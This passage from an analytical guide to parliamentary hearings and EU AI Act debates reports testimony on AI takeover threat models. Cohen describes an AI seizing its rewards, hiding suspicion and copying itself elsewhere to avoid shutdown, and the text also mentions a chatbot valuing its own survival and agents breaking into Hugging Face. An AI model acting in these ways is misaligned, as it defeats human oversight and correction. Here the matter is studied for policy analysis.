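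Committees release the video of a session before the transcript. The day after it questioned four AI companies, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee posted *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), in which it linked to the recording and promised a transcript "shortly". The date on a Commons transcript can be slightly earlier than the date it went online. The transcript for 25 January 2023 has that day's date on its front page, but it went online on the 26th, according to UK Parliament's *Oral evidence transcript* (2023).

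Lords committees and joint committees of both Houses label their transcripts "uncorrected" or "corrected". An uncorrected transcript carries a request that anyone using it publicly make clear that members and witnesses haven't had a chance to correct it. Members and witnesses have 14 days to send corrections, which are supposed to be small, to the committee's clerk. In *Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology (non-inquiry session)* (2024), held in November 2024, the chair of the Lords Science and Technology Committee told the minister, Peter Kyle, to expect a transcript for "any minor corrections". The corrected version doesn't mark the changes, so readers have to check the video to find them. The Commons transcripts used here have neither label.

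Official transcripts also contain uncorrected mistakes. One from the Joint Committee on Human Rights is headed "Wednesday 14 January 2025", but that date was a Tuesday. Its questions start at number 53, and those in the committee's *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025), from 17 December 2025, end at 52, so the session took place in January 2026.

Committees number questions consecutively through an inquiry and cite the numbers in their reports. In *Guardrails for growth*, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee says that frontier AI is advancing faster than people's ability to manage its risks, and cites questions 6, 7, 13, 16 and 23 in a footnote. Because the numbers are low, these questions were probably put to the inquiry's first panel, which was Kokotajlo and three other researchers. A reader can look up the answers and judge whether they support the committee's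 claim.

### What to compare when there is no opening statement

For UK committees, a reader can compare the written evidence with the witness's answers, rather than with a speech as in the US Congress. A claim may be missing from the answers only because nobody asked about it. For each important claim in the written evidence, it helps to note whether a member asked about it, the witness raised it while answering another question, or neither.

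Ministers sometimes get more room to make statements of their own. Kyle's chair invited him to make a short opening statement. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, made an announcement during questioning when he appeared on 30 November 2026 before the Liaison Committee, which consists of the chairs of other committees. The Liaison Committee's *Evidence from the Prime Minister* (2026) shows that he ended his first answer, about a cyber-attack, by saying he had "something significant to say about AI" and wondering whether this was the moment. The chair told him they would come to it, and he made the announcement in reply to a later question. Anyone who reads only that later exchange could mistake a prepared statement for a long answer.

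### "It could kill everyone"

The Commons Science and Technology Committee began taking evidence in public for its inquiry into AI governance on 25 January 2023, almost four months before Altman appeared in the Senate. Its first witnesses were two Oxford researchers, Michael Cohen, a doctoral student, and Michael Osborne, a professor of machine learning. (Osborne's college uses the first name Maike, so a search needs both.)

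Osborne did not mention extinction in two early answers to the Commons Science and Technology Committee, recorded in *Governance of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023). Graham Stringer asked where AI was going and "whether we should be frightened of it or not", and Osborne predicted rapid change. When Stringer turned to regulation, Osborne listed bias, privacy, military uses, social media and disrupted labour markets. A reader who stopped there would think Osborne worried only about ordinary harms.

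Cohen raised extinction in reply to a question from Tracey Crouch about much smaller risks, those AI poses to its users and to people who encounter it "in everyday life". Cohen said that superhuman AI, meaning AI better than people at pretty much any task, carried a different class of risk, "which is that it could kill everyone".

He explained this with animals. A dog that people train with treats learns to do what they want, unless it finds the treat cupboard. A bear would probably take the bag of treats by force. Developers train AI in a broadly similar way, by rewarding it. Cohen argued that a system powerful enough to seize control of its own rewards would do so, and would then put as much energy as it could into keeping that control, leaving none for people. His argument gave a reason for AI to resist correction. Russell and Bengio left that step out of their Senate speeches six months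 later.

Crouch said he had implied that nobody could mitigate the risk. "No, it can," he replied, and she said "Thank goodness." Cohen thought the danger came only from systems that plan far ahead using a model of the world they have learned. He didn't expect it from programs that only make predictions, or from ones that imitate people. Governments could therefore ban certain algorithms and keep most of the economic value of AI. (At this point the transcript has him "training a human to imitate AI", which is almost certainly backwards. Only the video can show whether he misspoke.)

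Stephen Metcalfe referred to Cohen's "Terminator" plot and asked, "surely we can just pull the plug?" Cohen agreed that people could do so today, but said a much smarter system would avoid raising suspicion while people could still unplug it, and might first copy itself to a machine nobody knew about. Metcalfe called this "an unrealistic scenario" and asked instead about checking whether an AI gives repeatable results.

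Something Metcalfe said earlier in the session may explain his scepticism. He had founded a parliamentary group on AI in 2016 because of talk that it would replace workers, but years later, he said, "we have not really seen any impact". Having seen one prediction not come true, he had some reason to doubt a larger one, although the two were about different things.

Aaron Bell asked directly about extinction, comparing the fear to the old worry that the particle accelerator at CERN might accidentally end the universe. He asked whether AI could realistically be a problem within 30 years. Cohen said yes, and added that academics had looked closely at both worries and only the one about AI had survived. That is a fair reply to the comparison, but it doesn't show how many academics agreed with him. Osborne also called the bleak scenario realistic, because AI that captured what makes humans special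 could threaten people as people had threatened the dodo.

Bell doubted that regulation could work when some countries might ignore it. Cohen asked him to imagine a button on Mars labelled "geopolitical dominance" that actually killed everyone. He argued that if every country understood this, none would race to press it. The argument depends on every country sharing that understanding. A government that thinks it can control superhuman AI will expect to gain dominance from it, and so will still have a reason to race.

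Cohen was less alarming about timing. He saw a small chance of something like this in five years, and some chance that it wouldn't happen for another 60.

The pair's written evidence used the words "catastrophic" and "existential risk", as Bell pointed out. Neither witness said "existential" in his answers, but unlike Amodei, they didn't choose milder language instead. Cohen said "kill everyone" and Osborne spoke of technology that "eliminates all human life". The written evidence also described the economic benefits of AI. When the chair, Greg Clark, asked Cohen to talk about those, he said good imitations of people could produce much of what people produce, far more cheaply. So members raised both the benefits and the dangers described in the written evidence, but Cohen had already volunteered the dangers in his answer to Crouch.

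Accounts of the session emphasised different parts of it. *Oxford researchers warn about the dangers of AI*, in the student newspaper Cherwell, opens by saying that researchers warned MPs that AI could "kill everyone". Only Cohen used the phrase, although Osborne later endorsed everything Cohen had said. The opening also leaves out that Cohen meant one particular kind of superhuman AI and thought regulation could prevent it. Computer Weekly led with Osborne's warning that companies were dropping safeguards in an arms race. Exeter College, Oxford's *Fellow in Engineering Science Professor Maike Osborne speaks* mentions "simple and amusing animal analogies", one of which involved the dodo.

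### How a Lords committee stated the odds

The Lords Communications and Digital Committee chose witnesses who were likely to disagree for its inquiry into large language models. The first panel (*Large language models*, 2023) included Ian Hogarth, the head of the government's Frontier AI Taskforce, who had warned in the *Financial Times* that spring about a race to "God-like AI". It also included Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor who has long criticised the idea of artificial general intelligence, and Ben Brooks of Stability AI. Stability AI published its models openly, so it had a commercial interest in how the committee judged their dangers.

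The Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) turned the disagreement into forecasts, each with a size of harm, a deadline and a likelihood. The committee thought a catastrophe that killed thousands of people in the UK and cost tens of billions of pounds was "not likely" within three years, but couldn't rule it out. It was "almost certain" that existential risks would not materialize within three years, and thought it "highly likely" that they would not within a decade.

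The deadlines make these judgements easier to check than Cohen's "could", but it isn't clear what their likelihood words mean. British intelligence analysts use a standard scale on which "almost certain" means at least 95% and "highly likely" means 80–90%. On that scale, the committee was allowing up to a 5% chance of an existential disaster by early 2027 and a 10–20% chance by 2034. "Not likely" would cover anything below about 55%.

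The members probably didn't mean that there was a 10% chance of extinction within ten years. Decision Marketing's *Govt's AI apocalypse fears 'put UK tech goldrush at risk'* reports that they also called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and a distraction from more immediate problems. They would be unlikely to write that if they believed the risk was so high. It is safest to quote the committee's words without converting them into percentages.

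The committee's main complaint, reported in SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024), was that the government had focused too much on a narrow idea of AI safety and should do more to seize opportunities and tackle near-term risks. The House debated the committee's report on 21 November 2024, when more than a quarter of the three years had passed.

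### Superintelligence in 2025 and 2026

By late 2025, UK lawmakers were raising the risk of extinction themselves. Lord Alton chairs the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both Houses. He mentions in *Joint Committee on Human Rights inquiry into artificial intelligence and human rights* (Alton, 2025) that he quoted Stephen Hawking and Geoffrey Hinton on existential threats while chairing the inquiry that autumn. He quoted Hawking again on 17 December, when the committee heard from Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, and Ethan Mollick, who studies AI and work at the Wharton business school. This suggests that he was already concerned before he heard from these two witnesses.

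Lord Murray asked both men for a ten-year forecast and, unusually, how certain they were of it. In the uncorrected transcript, Yampolskiy cites prediction-market forecasts of human-level AI between 2027 and 2030. He says superintelligence is very likely to follow soon, describes unprecedented unemployment, and then puts "a 90% chance" on "that happening within that timeframe". The first "that" could refer to any of these three developments. His next point, that having a capability isn't the same as deploying it, suggests he meant human-level AI. Nobody asked him to clarify, so the figure is risky to quote.

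Sir Desmond Swayne held up a book someone had sent him, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and asked the witnesses to rate their concern about superintelligence from one to ten. Yampolskiy answered "Eleven." Mollick said four or five, and Yampolskiy later said cheerfully that their average was about eight.

The scale measures worry, not probability, so a person who thought extinction had a 2% chance could reasonably answer ten, given what is at stake. Mollick was more sceptical about superintelligence, but told the committee not to let his answer of five discourage it from "listening to the 11s". Swayne had read only the book's introduction and hadn't heard of its author, so his question partly reflects what arrives in MPs' post. A campaign group may also have prompted a member's interest. Lord Hunt thanked one such group, ControlAI, for its support when he opened a Lords debate on 29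 January 2026 about an international moratorium on superintelligent AI (Hansard, 2026).

The human rights committee's January session included Iulian Serban of LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded. In February, members questioned the AI minister, Meta and Microsoft. Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK* lists existential risk, misinformation and child safety among the subjects.

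Exchanges with ministers in the Lords are evidence of government policy more than of the risk itself. On 26 January, Baroness Lloyd told Lord Hunt that people were still debating whether superintelligence was achievable, according to Hansard's *Superintelligent AI* (2026). Eight days later, Lord Leong said some experts believed AI could exceed human abilities by 2030 (Hansard records the question and answer). The difference need not mean that policy changed, because both statements can be true and the ministers were answering different questions, Lloyd about regulation and Leong about timing.

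After the break-in at Hugging Face, Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister on 4 September 2026. She asked whether companies' voluntary commitments were still sufficient, and objected that Matt Clifford had taken a lobbying role at Anthropic while chairing ARIA, a public research funder (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Clifford had spoken to the same committee for the government in November 2023. Anyone quoting his later views should mention the new job, though it isn't evidence that he was biased in 2023. In September 2026, more than 70 MPs and peers also asked Burnham to back a ban on superintelligence proposed by the MP Alex Sobel. The government said this was not the right approach (Stan, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, 2026).

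Kokotajlo told the business committee in October that "the risk tolerance across the industry is catastrophically high". Koopman (2026) quotes the full sentence, but its headline, *AI firms taking 'catastrophically high' risks, ex-OpenAI researcher warns MPs*, leaves out "tolerance" and applies the phrase to the risks themselves. Risk tolerance is how much danger a company is willing to accept, which someone could judge from its decisions without knowing how dangerous its models were.

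Liam Byrne, the business committee's chair, prompted Burnham's announcement in November. Byrne said some companies were starting to use AI to improve AI without people involved, which "obviously creates a new risk of loss of control", and asked about defences against this and AI-enabled attacks. According to Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), Burnham, the prime minister, replied by reading from a letter he had just received from the AI Security Institute. The institute believed, though it remained "highly uncertain", that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. Burnham proposed four principles: human control at every level, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and AI for good.

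He also said that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. That is evidence of misuse, so it doesn't support the institute's concern about control. Byrne had asked about both misuse and control, which made it easy to blend them in the answer.

The headline of Self (2026), in *Burnham*, has the prime minister saying that AI is nearing a "dangerous tipping point". That phrase isn't in his long answer to Byrne, so a writer should find it elsewhere in the official transcript before quoting it as spoken. Byrne's copy of the exchange sets some of Burnham's own words as a block quotation, in the same style as the passages from the letter, so a reader could wrongly attribute them to the institute.

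### How the questions differed from the Senate's

Seven MPs questioned Cohen and Osborne in January 2023. The table codes their first questions with the labels already used for the Senate.

| MP | First question | Comparison | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark | How to define AI | None | Ignored |
| Stringer | Whether AI's autonomy makes its future harder to predict | IBM's supposed forecast that the world needed one large computer | Ignored |
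| Fletcher | What the Turing test is | None | Ignored |
| Butler | What kinds of bias there are | None | Ignored |
| Metcalfe | Where AI has replaced workers | None | Ignored |
| Crouch | Whether anyone knows if or when "transformative" AI will come | None | Ignored |
| Bell | How realistic the existential risk is | The CERN accelerator | Accepted |

One in seven first questions was about catastrophe, compared with one in 17 in the Senate. These numbers are too small to show that MPs cared more about it than senators did, and the written evidence may have prompted Bell to ask.

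Senators and MPs differed more clearly in the comparisons they drew. Senators kept returning to social media, which no MP mentioned in that hour. The MPs talked about scientific scares and failed predictions, and Bell later brought up self-driving cars, which were years behind schedule. Senators mostly assumed that the danger was acting too late, while several of these MPs were more concerned with whether to believe the forecast at all. The committees' different remits partly explain these differences.

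Jobs came up more in London. None of the senators asked about employment in their first questions, but Metcalfe did, and Clark then asked whether AI would soon replace people instead of helping them. The Business and Trade Committee held a dedicated inquiry on the subject, *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026), which had reached question 237 by its final panel on 8 July.

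China came up less. Osborne mentioned an arms race between the US and China, and Clark asked what the metaphor meant, but no MP used China as a reason to hurry. No one mentioned China in the December 2025 session with Yampolskiy and Mollick. Britain is not a contender to lead the world in AI, so its lawmakers have less reason to ask which country will.

*Guardrails for growth* discusses China as a supplier of AI. The business committee worries that British companies will adopt cheap Chinese open models, which are hard to control after release. It notes that most of the leading models come from American and Chinese companies, beyond the reach of UK law. The remaining option is negotiation, which members of Congress repeatedly ran out of time to discuss. The committee has asked for evidence on a global AI safety convention, which it wants the UK to pursue during its G20 presidency in 2027.

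## Reading European Parliament debates on foundation models

The EU's AI Act covers the foreign companies that UK law doesn't, because it applies to any developer that offers a model in the EU. The European Parliament debated the Act in Strasbourg on 13 June 2023, before negotiating with national governments, and again on 12 March 2024, the day before the final vote. The recordings of those debates show little about how loss of control got into the law, because most of that work was done in writing.

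### Quoting the speech and not the interpreter

Most members speak for a minute or two. Commissioners get more time, as do rapporteurs, the members who steer a bill through Parliament and negotiate its final text. Interpreters have to keep up with members who often read fast from a script, and Parliament doesn't treat the interpretation as an authentic record. Quotations should therefore come from the original speech, translated by the writer if necessary.

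Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat and one of the two rapporteurs, opened the June debate by mentioning alarms about human extinction. In the verbatim report, the European Parliament's *Législation sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2023), he says the Act answers risks that already exist, "non quelli futuribili" ("not the *futuribili* ones"), a word that can mean either possible in the future or merely speculative. An interpreter who says "futuristic" makes him sound more dismissive than one who says "future".

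Official translations can mislead too. The European Parliament's press release *Artificial Intelligence Act* quotes Benifei's March speech in English as saying that "thanks to Parliament" the EU will ban unacceptable uses of AI. It leaves out his remark, recorded in the Parliament's *Verbatim report of proceedings* (2024), that this came "dopo un duro negoziato" (after a hard negotiation). The release also joins sentences from different parts of the speech without marking the gaps, so its quotation is really a summary by the press office.

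Keyword searches work even worse here than in the Senate transcripts. A search of the June report for "extinction" finds only Philippe Olivier, a French member of the right-wing ID group, mocking Greens who "dream of extinction". It misses Benifei's *estinzione* and the German member Alexandra Geese's *Aussterben*, both of which were about AI.

The reports also contain written statements that nobody spoke in the chamber. Ten members added them to the June debate and eight to the March debate. They appear after the chair closes the discussion, marked "in writing" in the member's own language. In her March statement, the Hungarian member Edina Tóth wrote that Parliament approved the Act on Wednesday, although the debate was on Tuesday. In the June debate she read out a rhyming speech that she said AI had written, so it is poor evidence of her own views.

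Some passages need to be checked against the video. The June report quotes the Finnish member Miapetra Kumpula-Natri as saying "now we hear police globally that do something", which makes no sense. It also quotes Margrethe Vestager, then a vice-president of the Commission, as listing "the freedom of surveillance", where she almost certainly meant freedom from surveillance.

### What members talked about

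Parliament adopted its negotiating position on the AI Act on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions (Agence Europe, *AI Act, MEPs adopt their position*). It approved the final Act on 13 March 2024 by 523 to 46, with 49 abstentions (Agence Europe, *European Parliament welcomes progress represented by agreement on legislation on artificial intelligence*, 2024).

The table counts everyone who spoke about the Act, including commissioners. A speaker counts once for each subject they mentioned, however briefly. Written statements don't count. The figures marked "about" could change by two or three, because members often alluded to a subject without naming it.

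| Subject | June 2023 (57 speakers) | March 2024 (29 speakers) |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction, loss of control or AI that surpasses people | 8 | 2 |
| Foundation models, chatbots or generative AI | about 12 | about 10 |
| Facial recognition, surveillance or police use of AI | about 30 | about 14 |
| Copyright | 3 | 3 |
| Jobs lost or changed | about 6 | about 3 |
| Innovation, business or competitiveness | about 35 | about 20 |

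One of the eight in June is doubtful. Alessandro Panza, an Italian member, spoke of AI's enormous destructive potential but didn't describe a disaster. The other seven used the subject in very different ways:

- Benifei mentioned extinction in order to set it aside. He attributed the fear to "sentient algorithms", although the argument for loss of control doesn't require a machine to feel anything.
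- Olivier said that experts expected machines to overtake human intelligence in 2029. He used this to argue that Europe was falling behind.
- Milan Uhrík, a Slovak member, described a Microsoft chatbot that told a student it would choose its own survival over a human's. He then asked who would go to prison if a self-driving car killed someone.
- Francesca Donato of Italy and Elżbieta Kruk of Poland both cited the open letter of March 2023 in which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful AI. Kruk warned against losing control of civilization, but the rules she praised were mostly bans on uses such as social scoring.
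- Barry Andrews, an Irish member, quoted Geoffrey Hinton's warning of "an existential threat to humanity". He replied that people had created nuclear weapons and genocide without AI, and concluded that the law should focus on how people use the technology.
- Geese asked who would board a plane with a 10% chance of crashing.

Geese was the only one who linked extinction to rules for large models, and she soon moved on to disinformation. She said that half of all AI researchers saw a 10% chance of extinction. That overstates a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts. About 17% of the researchers it contacted replied, and roughly half of those who did gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction.

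None of the eight explained why an AI system would resist correction. Uhrík's chatbot story came closest.

Surveillance took up far more time, because the conservative EPP group wanted exceptions to the ban on live facial recognition and members were going to vote on them the next day. Clare Daly, an Irish member of The Left, said that "AI will be used for surveillance and control", meaning control of people. Geoffroy Didier, a French conservative, accused the left of putting ideology before the search for missing children. Agence Europe's *On eve of European Parliament vote on ‘AI Act’, EPP lobbying* also concentrated on the facial recognition dispute.

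Dragoş Tudorache, the Romanian liberal who was the other rapporteur, said the political groups had reached "overwhelming consensus" on the rules for foundation models. Members who agree about something have little reason to use a one-minute speech to discuss it, so the low counts aren't good evidence that they thought powerful AI was harmless.

In March, only Tudorache and the German Green Sergey Lagodinsky came close to discussing catastrophe. Tudorache said that AI superior to human intelligence would raise ethical, moral "and yes, even existential questions". He may have meant questions about survival or about what it means to be human. Lagodinsky called the Act an attempt "to control the future developments before they control us", which could be a warning or just rhetoric.

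### The letter that came first

Two months before the June debate, twelve members had expressed much stronger concerns in writing. They included both rapporteurs and came from five of Parliament's seven political groups. In *A call to action on very powerful AI from the European Parliament* (2023), they said they shared some of the concerns in the pause letter but disagreed with its "more alarmist statements". They warned that inaction could widen the gap between the development of AI and "our ability to steer it".

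The members also promised to add rules for foundation models to the AI Act, which until then had mainly covered particular uses of AI. They asked the presidents of the Commission and the United States to call a world summit on very powerful AI, and told AI companies to keep control over how their systems evolved.

All twelve spoke in the June debate. Only Benifei mentioned extinction or loss of control, and he did so to set it aside. Anyone who watched only the video would conclude that the twelve hadn't thought about the subject.

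### How "control" entered the law

The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), the minutes of the June vote, gives the negotiating text's reference number as P9_TA(2023)0236. Article 28b of that text covers foundation models. The final text, the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), calls them general-purpose AI models and singles out those with "systemic risk".

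| | Parliament's text, June 2023 | Final Act, March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has safety duties | Developers of all foundation models | Developers of models with systemic risk |
| Compute threshold | None | 10²⁵ operations in training |
| Risks named | Health, safety, rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law | A longer list that includes accidents, weapons, cyber-attacks, models that copy themselves, and problems of control |
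| Main safety duties | Reduce foreseeable risks; test the model; make it predictable, secure and "corrigible" | Test the model, including by attacking it; reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; keep the model secure |

The threshold is based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Ten thousand chips that each do 400 trillion useful operations a second would reach the threshold of 10²⁵ in about 29 days. Outside estimates put GPT-4 somewhat above it. Crossing the threshold creates a presumption that the developer can contest. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold or change the threshold itself.

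Systemic risk is broader than catastrophic risk. The Act defines it by a model's reach and by its effects on health, safety, security, rights or society as a whole, so a widely used model that discriminates could pose a systemic risk. The Act refers to catastrophic risk most clearly in recital 110, which mentions "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Recitals are numbered paragraphs that explain a law's purpose. They impose no duties themselves, but they help courts and regulators interpret the binding articles.

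The same phrase appears in the declaration that the EU and 28 countries signed at the UK's AI summit on 1 November 2023. Most of the rest of the recital's list, including models that copy themselves, closely follows a code of conduct the G7 had published two days earlier. The recital cites "international approaches" as its source. Its wording on control therefore came from diplomacy, partly at a summit that Britain called and that was much like the one the twelve members had requested.

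Negotiators from Parliament, the Council and the Commission then had to agree to include it. They settled the Act in closed talks that ended on 8 December 2023. In March 2024, Thierry Breton, the commissioner in charge, called the rules for general-purpose models an initiative of Parliament, and Benifei said that Parliament had held firm on the safety of the most powerful ones. Both men had reason to praise Parliament just before a vote, but the April letter supports their accounts, though it doesn't show who proposed the threshold or the sentence about control.

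The video can't establish who proposed what. Tudorache remarked in March that he would have thanked the Council "if they were here, but they are not". Petar Vitanov, a Bulgarian Social Democrat, complained that EU procedures were "too opaque". The best source is the negotiators' four-column table, which sets the three institutions' versions beside the draft compromise. The public can request these tables from Parliament.

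So catastrophic risk entered the Act mainly through a letter, diplomatic texts and closed negotiation. Comparing the speeches with these sources is a little unfair, because members gave the speeches when the text was nearly fixed. Tudorache said the negotiators had started from more than 3,000 amendments, and members did most of the work on those in committee.

After the vote, independent experts, including Bengio, led the drafting of a more detailed code of practice that developers can follow to meet their duties. The 2025 version lists loss of control as one of four systemic risks that signatories must assess. Digital Watch's *How the EU’s GPAI Code Shapes Safe and Trustworthy AI Governance* (2026) reports that Benifei presented the code as part of Parliament's approach. In *EU CoP's Security Focus*, Bengio says the important thing is to secure the AI of the next one to three years. That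 recording is useful for understanding his reasons, but he wasn't speaking to Parliament.

### When outsiders speak to members

Parliament's committees question outside experts. Their meetings are filmed but have no verbatim report, so the original-language audio is the only full source. According to ALLAI's *Catelijne speaks at European Parliament on AI Act*, Stuart Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark spoke at a joint committee hearing, apparently in March 2022. Catelijne Muller, who leads the Dutch group ALLAI, told the same hearing that the draft AI Act left out general-purpose AI. Members therefore knew about the gap months before ChatGPT appeared.

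On 14 July 2026, the internal market committee questioned Anthropic. The committee had asked for the company's head of public policy, but Anthropic sent Donny Greenberg, a member of its technical staff. White reports in *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty* that MEPs asked about Europe's dependence on American AI, after the US government had temporarily blocked foreigners from using some of Anthropic's models. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, asked how the company would keep its model out of "the wrong hands", a question about misuse. White reports no questions about loss of control, though Greenberg was probably better placed to answer them than a policy chief.

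Misuse was also the subject that spring, when members discussed Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that is good at finding security flaws. Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models* reports that Leila Chaibi of The Left doubted that EU rules could cope with open models as capable as Mythos, which might be only six to twelve months away. A Commission official replied that the EU's cybersecurity rules were "designed to be future-proof".

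Russell returned to Brussels in February 2026. PauseAI's *EU parliamentarians acknowledge the catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence* quotes him telling members that "we are on a trajectory towards a loss of control". It also reports that Benifei called loss of control a real threat. This was a meeting, not a committee hearing. PauseAI campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligence, so its account is likely to favour remarks that support its cause. According to that account, Russell said most experts put the chance of extinction at 10–50% if companies build superintelligence. The 2022 survey can't confirm that, because its questions didn't cover superintelligence in those terms.

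### Delay, liability and treaties

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the AI Omnibus, a bill to simplify the Act, which had become law by October 2026. The main delay it proposed was to the duties for high-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applications. The rules for powerful models stayed on schedule, and White reported that the EU's AI Office would start enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026. A member who calls for "delaying the AI Act" may therefore have no view on foundation models, and it helps to note which duties the member means.

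Members also disagreed about who should pay for damage. The Commission had withdrawn a separate bill on AI liability, and some members wanted it back. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Green member: "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative." The comparison treats AI as a faulty product, as Hawley's liability rule does.

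Talk of catastrophe was more prominent in a plenary debate on global AI governance on 22 October 2026. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that several members compared AI's potential risks to those of nuclear weapons. Michael McNamara, the Irish rapporteur for the Omnibus, said that the EU had to talk to people it disagreed with, "and that means talking to China". McNamara had steered the simplification of the Act through Parliament and was also calling for international talks, so support for lighter rules at home doesn't show that a member dismisses the danger.

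Three weeks later, Parliament passed a non-binding resolution that called for an international agreement on technologies that affect global security. The vote was 405 to 133, with 60 abstentions, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* (2026). Most of the resolution concerned the use of AI in EU institutions and democratic processes, so the 405 votes can't be counted as votes for an AI treaty.

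### Exaggerated or neglected?

Some critics think that talk of catastrophe distorted the Act. Benifei pointed out in June 2023 that the alarms often came from the big technology companies themselves. Parliament's first text put safety duties on every foundation model, but the final Act applies them only to the largest. Van Sparrentak said in March that she had wanted mandatory testing for all large language models. Concern about future disasters may have helped narrow the rules to a handful of models.

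The day before a negotiating round in October 2023, Amnesty International's *Parliament must stand strong on AI Act fundamental rights protections* (2023), an open letter from several organisations, urged the rapporteurs to defend limits on AI in policing and migration. Parliament then kept binding rules for powerful models but lost its full ban on live facial recognition in public. The negotiators may have given up the ban to keep the rules, but no speaker in the March 2024 debate said so. Svenja Hahn, a German liberal, blamed the national governments for the lost ban.

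The narrowing may also have been a concession to France, Germany and Italy, which opposed binding rules for foundation models in November 2023, partly to protect European developers. A threshold that spared smaller models was an obvious compromise, whether or not anyone in the talks feared extinction.

The opposite complaint is that the Act neglects the worst risks. Maxime Fournes, the head of PauseAI, told members that the Act was not designed to address the existential risk from a race to superintelligence. The speeches and much of the Act's text support him. The Act requires no licence before training, and the company that builds a model does most of the assessment itself.

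Fournes has the better case about what the Act can do, but the critics of exaggeration are right that the Act's safety duties cover fewer models than Parliament first wanted. Under the Act, the Commission can fine a developer or make it withdraw a dangerous model from the EU market. But a withdrawal order would do little about a model that had already copied itself to computers elsewhere, which is one of the risks recital 110 lists.

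## Tracking how witnesses and lawmakers changed position

In May 2023 Sam Altman suggested to a US Senate committee that AI companies should need a licence before releasing a model. Two years later he told another Senate committee that a "heavy-handed prior approval" process would be "disastrous". This was mostly a reversal, but the phrase "heavy-handed" came from the senator who asked the question, and the second committee's chairman had made clear that he disliked regulation.

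### How to follow one claim

Start with a proposal or claim that is narrow enough for someone to be clearly for or against it. "Regulation" is too broad, because almost every witness supports some of it. "Developers must get government permission before they release their most powerful models" is narrow enough. Then find each occasion on which the person addressed it, and copy out their words and the question that prompted them. Next to each quotation, note:

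- the committee, or whoever else was listening
- the speaker's role at the time
- what had happened since the last appearance

Without these notes, a reader could easily think someone had changed their mind when only the audience had changed. In May 2025, at a hearing called "Winning the AI Race", Senator Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, asked how Congress could get more of the world to adopt American AI, and how the US was doing at developing talent. In September 2026, at a hearing called "Rogue AI", he worried that companies weren't reporting accidents with AI agents. By then he was the senior Democrat on the panel rather than one of many members, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Someone can hold both concerns at once, so his questions aren't evidence that he changed his mind.

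The best comparisons are of the same person, in the same role, at hearings of the same committee. These are rare because witnesses seldom testify to the same committee twice and lawmakers move between committees.

### Altman on licensing

| Date | Audience | Altman's position on permission before release | What had happened since the last appearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Senate Judiciary subcommittee | Suggests licensing and testing above a capability threshold; would form an agency to grant and withdraw licences | First appearance |
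| June 2023 | The same senators, in writing | Supports licensing for "future generations of the most highly capable foundation models" | He had signed a public statement on the risk of extinction |
| May 2025 | Senate Commerce Committee | Calls a process of prior approval "disastrous", but says self-regulation isn't enough | Donald Trump had returned to office; Chinese models had nearly caught up |
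| June 2026 | Members of Congress, in private | Opposes required approval; wants more money for government testing | Trump had asked companies to submit models for testing voluntarily |

The quotations from May 2025 come from a rush transcript by Tech Policy Press, the site that Hendrix edits. The transcript contains errors, such as calling Senator Tim Sheehy a representative, so the printed record from the Senate Commerce Committee (2025) is safer to quote.

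Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican chairing the hearing, asked Altman how much it would harm "winning the race" if America followed the EU and set up a heavy-handed approval process. The question was leading, and Altman only had to agree. California's legislature had passed an AI safety bill, SB 1047, and the governor had vetoed it, but Cruz had just said that the bill was "overwhelmingly defeated".

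Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, spoke next. He said nobody on his side was proposing European-style approval, and asked whether self-regulation was enough. "No, I think some policy is good," Altman replied. He added that learning more "about how the world works" had made him more afraid that policy "could go too far". Schatz didn't ask what Altman had learned, but this is the best evidence in the record that Altman changed his mind, because he said so himself.

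In the same answer, Altman said that people who board a plane want to trust that it is safe without testing it themselves. But a US regulator has to certify an airliner's design before it carries passengers, so his comparison supports prior approval.

Cruz had asked Altman about government approval, which is different from a company testing its own model. The summary that Tech Policy Press put above the transcript misstates what Altman rejected, saying he called it "disastrous" to require AI developers to vet their systems before release. The blogger thezvi repeated the summary in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* and asked whether OpenAI planned not to vet its systems. Later in the hearing, Altman told Senator John Hickenlooper that outside testers were a critical part of OpenAI's process.

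The audience explains some of the difference between Altman's testimony in 2023 and 2025, since his tone was close to the chairman's both times. In 2025, the chairman, Cruz, opened by praising the light regulation of the internet in the 1990s. Altman said this had inspired him, put aside his script, and told a story about learning to program in his attic during the internet boom. "I don't want to live in Europe either," he added. The chairman in 2023 had wanted to write rules and thanked Altman for setting an example to the industry.

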